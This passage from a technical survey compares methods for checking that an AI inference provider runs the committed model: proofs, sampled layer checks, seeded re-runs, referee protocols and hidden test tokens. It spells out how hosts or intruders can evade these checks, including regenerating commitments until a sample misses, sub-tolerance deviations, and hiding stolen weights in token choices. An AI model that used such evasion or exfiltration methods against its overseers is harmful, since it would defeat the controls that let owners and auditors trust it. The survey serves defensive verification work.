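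Faster hardware explains part of the progress since 2024. Sable's proving time per parameter and token for Qwen2.5-32B is 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's, but its GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100 and a higher clock speed. Better methods account for most of the improvement unless the newer GPU is more than six times as fast for this work.

FlashProve is the stronger choice among these systems for a closed model because it hides the weights and works at the scale of commercial models. Sable suits an auditor of an open model who needs the complete reply or a longer context.

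### Proving the model that the provider already runs

FlashProve-Next, which Song developed alone and published in November 2026, is designed to leave the provider's normal inference software unchanged. The software only has to save intermediate values as it runs, and a separate prover later produces proofs for a random sample of the computation steps and generated tokens.

The default settings catch cheating only if at least half of the computation, measured by the work involved, or half of the generated tokens break the rules. A provider that reaches this threshold passes 105 random checks with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success is about 2⁻⁴¹. There are three groups of 105 checks, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

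This is reasonable protection against a provider that swaps in a cheaper model to save money, since the swap affects nearly every step. It would not reliably catch an intruder who runs the right model but changes one number in a payment instruction. Song lists small output changes among the attacks the system does not cover.

The prototype is also slow. With a lighter setting of 153 checks, it took 450.2 seconds to prove an answer from Qwen3-0.6B on an Nvidia RTX 6000D. Sable needs about a fifth of that time for a model with over 50 times as many parameters. Song has not yet proved that the version used in the 450.2-second test is zero-knowledge. FlashProve-Next avoids the accuracy loss of an integer model, but a provider of a large closed model cannot rely on it yet.

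### What a valid proof does not show

**The committed model may be poor or unsafe.** A developer can commit to a model that gives false medical advice or contains a hidden backdoor, and an honest run of that model will produce valid proofs. A proof is evidence of quality or safety only if someone has evaluated the committed weights. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this use, in which an auditor or user could find out whether the running model is the one outside testers evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

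For this to work, the testers have to publish the commitment to the model they tested, and the client has to compare it with the one in the proof. The testers should also test the integer version, because in Sable it often chooses different tokens from the original. If the provider replaces its commitment, as FlashProve's limit occasionally requires, it also has to show that the new commitment contains the same weights.

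**The prompt is not private from the provider.** The prover needs the prompt to run the model and produce the proof. Merbaum and colleagues point out that the server in such systems therefore sees the prompt, as it does in an ordinary service.

Cryptographers can combine proofs with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data. Each can require orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary inference, so combining them is impractical for large models. A provider could instead run both the model and the prover inside an enclave. The enclave would hide the prompt, and the proof would still expose wrong results if someone broke into the enclave. The provider would need both the protected hardware and the extra computation for the proof.

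**The provider can still choose when to answer.** After seeing the client's random number for Sable's sampling, the provider can calculate the answer and, if it dislikes the result, pretend that the request failed and get another chance when the client retries with a new number. Solberg suggests that clients count the failed requests for each prompt. A client can also turn off random sampling, so that the same prompt always gives the same answer.

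In Sable, even an honest prover has to refuse if an intermediate value leaves its allowed range, because the integer model then has no defined result. If the weights are open, anyone who can run the model can confirm that this happened.

**A proof covers only the computation it describes.** Razzaq reports that Anthropic suggests regulators could use proofs to confirm that hardware is serving inference, as part of rules on the pace of AI development. But the provider may have other machines or unused time that the proofs don't cover. The regulator would still need to know how much computing power the provider has and how much of it the proofs account for.

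## Checking a sample or re-running part of the work

Proving every step takes far too much computation for ordinary chat, so several systems check only part of the work. A single wrong answer has a good chance of passing, but the client will almost certainly catch a host that cheats often.

### Commit, then sample

1. The host runs the model and records the hidden state between each pair of layers. It sends the client the answer and a commitment to the whole record.
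2. The client picks some layers at random.
3. The host opens the hidden states before and after each chosen layer.
4. The client checks that the layer's committed weights turn one state into the other, either by recomputing the layer or by verifying a proof.

Suppose the host alters one of 80 layers and the client checks eight at random. The client catches the host with probability 8/80, or 10%. If the host does the same on n requests and the client draws a new sample each time, the client catches it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 52% after seven requests and 99% after 44.

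In general, if b of M layers are wrong and the client checks s of them, it misses them all with probability

C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s layers out of M. With eight wrong layers out of 80, the client catches the host 59% of the time. A host that swaps the whole model and commits to the swapped model's record gets every layer wrong, so any sample exposes it.

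These odds are good enough against a covert host, which cheats to save money. Replacing one layer saves little, and saving more usually means altering more layers, which raises the chance of detection. Even at a 10% detection rate, cheating loses money on average if the penalty is more than nine times the gain. But an intruder who wants to falsify one bank payment needs to alter only one layer once, and would go undetected 90% of the time. To catch that intruder with 99% probability, the bank would have to check all 80 layers.

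The host must also commit before it can predict the sample. *Seal, Then Sample* measures what happens if the sample comes from a hash of the host's own commitment. As with a hash-based Freivalds check, the host can try different commitments in private until the sample misses every false piece. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. When ten of 25 pieces were checked and two of the 25 were false, a single attempt should fail 65% of the time, but the host needed only three attempts on average to escape detection. The client should therefore record exactly one commitment per request and only then send a random number that determines the sample, and a retry must not give the host a new sample.

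### Proving a few layers

*Seal, Then Sample* builds on DeepProve and replaces the recomputation in step 4 with a proof, so the client doesn't need the weights. It always proves the pieces that contain the prompt and the answer, plus a random selection of the others. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the developers committed to one run in 47 pieces and varied how many they proved.

| Random pieces proved | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Chance of catching one false piece |
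|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
| 5 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 10 | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
| all 45 | 1,256 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

The last column leaves out the two end pieces, which the system always proves. Checking 11% of the remaining pieces takes 22% of the time for a full proof, because the host still has to commit to everything and prove the end pieces.

The developers also ran Llama-2-70B with a maximum length of eight tokens. They proved five of 163 pieces, three of them chosen at random, in about 21 minutes on a CPU server. Verification took 46.3 seconds. If one of the 161 pieces eligible for random selection were false, an audit would catch it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. A client would therefore need 160 audits to have a 95% chance of catching a server that repeatedly cheated this way. A fine charged only when cheating was caught would have to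 be at least 54 times the gain from cheating if the client audited every request, and 537 times if it audited one in ten.

This is weak assurance for the time it takes. Sable proved every step of a much longer run in far less time, although on a smaller model and with a GPU. The integer run of the 70B model took another 13.5 hours, so the prototype is far from practical at that size. The prototype's cryptographic setup is also suitable only for timing tests, because whoever generated the parameters could forge proofs. The developers' company, TrueOpen, plans to use the protocol in a commercial inference network.

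Proving several requests together takes less time per request but gives fewer chances to catch a cheating server. Proving twelve short TinyLlama requests together took 181.9 seconds, about 15 seconds each, compared with 99 seconds for one alone. All twelve share one random sample, so they count as one audit.

### Opening a path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the host commits to every intermediate number in the run and the client checks a random path through them. This avoids proofs of arithmetic.

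1. The client picks a random number aⱼ in the model's output.
2. The host opens aⱼ, all the numbers aᵢ that feed into it and the weights wᵢⱼ that connect them.
3. The client checks that aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ), where φ is the activation function.
4. It picks one of the aᵢ at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the prompt.

Checking isolated numbers would work less well, because similar models behave almost identically in their early layers. A path always includes the late layers and ends at an input the host cannot change.

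For Llama-2-7B, committing to the run took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. The client needs 12.4 milliseconds to check a path. The opened data take up about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's proof. About half of the opened data is weights, because the client holds only a commitment to them. The openings therefore reveal part of the model, so a provider that keeps its weights secret would need to add zero-knowledge protection.

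The security argument relies on a statistical assumption called trace separation, which says that if two models give sufficiently different outputs, their intermediate numbers also differ enough for the test to detect. Nobody has proved this for real language models. Anchuri and colleagues tested it on the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B with 25 short texts. The average difference rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, and checking random paths distinguished the two models every time.

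They also tried to forge records for a false output. In about 3.5 million path evaluations, the forged numbers never came closer than 0.37 to the honest ones. When they swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and searched for intermediate numbers to match, the smallest gap was 0.031. These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure distance from the honest numbers, which the client does not have. The client tests only whether neighbouring numbers fit together, and a record far from the honest one can still fit almost everywhere.

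For example, a host could change one number in a hidden state of length 4,096 and run all the later layers correctly. If the change is large enough, the answer changes too. Every check passes except the one on the altered number, which a random path reaches with probability 1/4,096. The client would need about 2,800 independent paths for a 50% chance of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave security against arbitrary forgeries as an open problem. For now, their protocol is useful against a provider that runs a different model and submits that model's real record.

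### Choosing the layers that matter most

*TensorCommitments* is designed to make a small sample more informative by favouring influential layers. It ranks layers by a statistical property of their weights that tends to indicate how strongly each one affects the output. The client then requests some intermediate values from the selected layers and recomputes them to check that they match within a tolerance. The client needs the weights of those layers but no GPU.

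On LLaMA2-13B, the commitment and openings added 98.6 milliseconds to an inference that took 10.2 seconds, an overhead of 0.97%. The client's work took 12 milliseconds. The system detected 96% of the tested attacks, including 99% of runs that skipped layers, 92% of those that used simplified weight matrices and 90% of those that used 4-bit weights. These rates apply to particular attacks, so a host that designs a new one may evade detection more often.

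A host that knows the ranking can cheat in layers the client never checks. When the client always checked the top-ranked layers, such a host went undetected every time, but only 4.0% of its attacks both went undetected and changed the output. When the client chose layers uniformly at random, 19.8% of attacks went undetected, and 10.6% both went undetected and changed the output. The ranking is therefore better against the tested attacks, but random choice leaves no layer permanently safe for the host. A client can mix the two so that every layer has some chance of being checked.

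Checking a layer does not detect errors below the tolerance. *Seal, Then Sample* cites a construction by Zamir in which small deviations, each within the tolerance for its layer, steer a network's final result. Checking more layers would not expose such an attack.

### Re-running requests with the same random seed

A trusted party that holds the weights can re-run a random selection of requests. This takes less time than generating the answers did, because the verifier can use prefill, which typically handles 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as decoding.

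The verifier also has to know how the host chose each token. Some earlier methods, such as TOPLOC, compare a few of the host's intermediate values with those from a re-run. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that this shows only that the values match the text. A host could write any text, run it through the right model afterwards and submit the resulting values.

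DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, closes this gap by fixing the random seed in advance. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.60, "dog" 0.30 and "fish" 0.10, and the seed produces the number 0.62. One common sampling rule adds up the probabilities in order and picks the first token whose running total exceeds that number. The totals are 0.60, 0.90 and 1, so the host must return "dog". If the seed had produced 0.601, a small rounding difference could have made "cat" the right choice, so the verifier should accept either token. Rounding could not explain "fish" in either case. The verifier estimates how likely an honest machine was to choose each returned token, and flags any token whose estimated likelihood is below a threshold.

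Rinberg and colleagues report that DiFR's comparison of tokens distinguishes a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 output tokens, with an area under the curve above 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). The host sends nothing beyond the answer. Another version also compares compressed hidden states and needs as few as two tokens for the same accuracy, but the host has to send those states too.

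### Catching weight theft through answers

The same comparison can protect a model's owner against an intruder who controls one of the owner's inference servers. The intruder could hide the model's weights in ordinary answers, for example by choosing between plausible tokens according to the next bits of the stolen file. An accomplice who receives the answers could reassemble the file.

Rinberg and colleagues propose that a separate gateway log every prompt, answer and seed, and that an isolated server re-run a random selection. A token is suspicious if the model could not have produced it with the logged seed. An intruder hiding data in the answers must either risk detection or change tokens only where rounding could have led the model to choose a different one.

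For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduced the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for a service that handles millions of answers.

The verification server needs a full copy of the weights, so the owner has to protect it at least as well as the inference servers. The owner must also protect the logs from tampering and keep secret which answers will be checked, or the intruder could hide data in the others. The method does not detect leaks through timing or other side channels. It also would not flag a model whose intended behaviour includes revealing its own weights.

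### Settling a dispute between two servers

A client without the weights can instead send the same request to two servers. If their answers differ and at least one server is honest, a referee can find out which is right by recomputing a single step. Anchuri and colleagues adapt this method, called refereed delegation, to neural networks.

Each server commits to its list of intermediate numbers in a fixed order. Each entry also includes a hash of everything before it, so if the servers' entries match at one position, all their earlier entries match too. The referee compares the entries in the middle of the list. If they match, the first disagreement is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first half. The referee then repeats the comparison on that half, halving the search range each time.

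Suppose the servers disagree at step 8. The referee compares their results at step 4, where they agree, then at step 6, where they disagree, and then at step 5, where they agree, so step 6 is the first disagreement. Both servers accept the inputs to step 6, so the referee opens the relevant weights from the model's commitment and recomputes that step. Finding the first disagreement in a run of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds.

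This protocol catches even one altered number, which sampling would probably miss. Both servers need the weights, while the client and referee need only the commitment. The client pays for the computation twice, and won't notice a wrong answer if both servers return it. Some blockchain systems avoid duplicating the computation by accepting a result unless someone challenges it, but this requires someone to watch for wrong results.

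The servers' results must also match bit for bit. If two honest servers round differently, their results would diverge at an early step, and the referee could reject one server over a harmless difference. Integer arithmetic or the exact reproduction of GPU rounding described earlier would solve this.

### Hiding test tokens in a private prompt

If the host cannot read its input, the client can include test questions that the host cannot recognise. Pal and colleagues use this idea to add integrity checks to a system that already hides the prompt with secure multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption.

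1. A trusted party runs the public model on many short token sequences and publishes the resulting scores for every possible next token.
2. The client picks one sequence, usually of three tokens, and inserts the tokens at random positions in its prompt. It sets the attention mask so that the test tokens and the real prompt ignore each other.
3. The host processes the hidden input and returns the scores at every position.
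4. The client compares the scores at the test positions with the published ones.

The client needs the published scores but not the weights. Pal and colleagues measured the total difference between the two sets of scores for small Llama and Qwen models. The first row below gives the largest difference, and the other rows give the smallest.

| What the host ran | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The right model, with a different batch size | 4.08 | 10.91 |
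| The model after one fine-tuning step on one example | 471 | 1,090 |
| The model with 8-bit weights | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model from the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, which separates the honest runs from all the others. But the honest figures come from ordinary GPU runs, and private computation may introduce different rounding errors, so a designer should measure the honest difference again in the actual system.

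Secure multi-party computation hides the tokens but not their number, so the host may still be able to skip or alter some positions. With 100 prompt tokens and three test tokens, a host that corrupts one random position goes undetected with probability 100/103, or about 97%. A host that skips half the positions goes undetected about one time in eight. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against relying on this protocol alone when using multi-party computation.

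Their stronger protocol also marks the real tokens. The client adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the prompt's token vectors, and a small trained program later predicts the pattern from the final hidden state at each position. A host that skips a position has at most a 1% chance of matching the pattern there. But the program is right only about 99% of the time, and the client accepts an answer only if every position matches. If the mistakes are independent, the client would wrongly reject 72% of honest runs with a 128-token prompt.

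With a two-server privacy system called SIGMA, this protocol took 22.1 seconds to produce one token from Llama-2-7B, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM. A 100-token answer took 38 minutes instead of almost ten hours. Newer proof systems such as FlashProve have since made that comparison outdated, so the main reason to choose hidden test tokens is that the client wants to keep the prompt secret anyway.

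This method protects integrity only if the test tokens stay secret. If the two servers collude, they can read the test tokens, answer those correctly and falsify the rest. The privacy system must also be secure against malicious hosts, because otherwise a single server that deviates from the protocol might find the test tokens.
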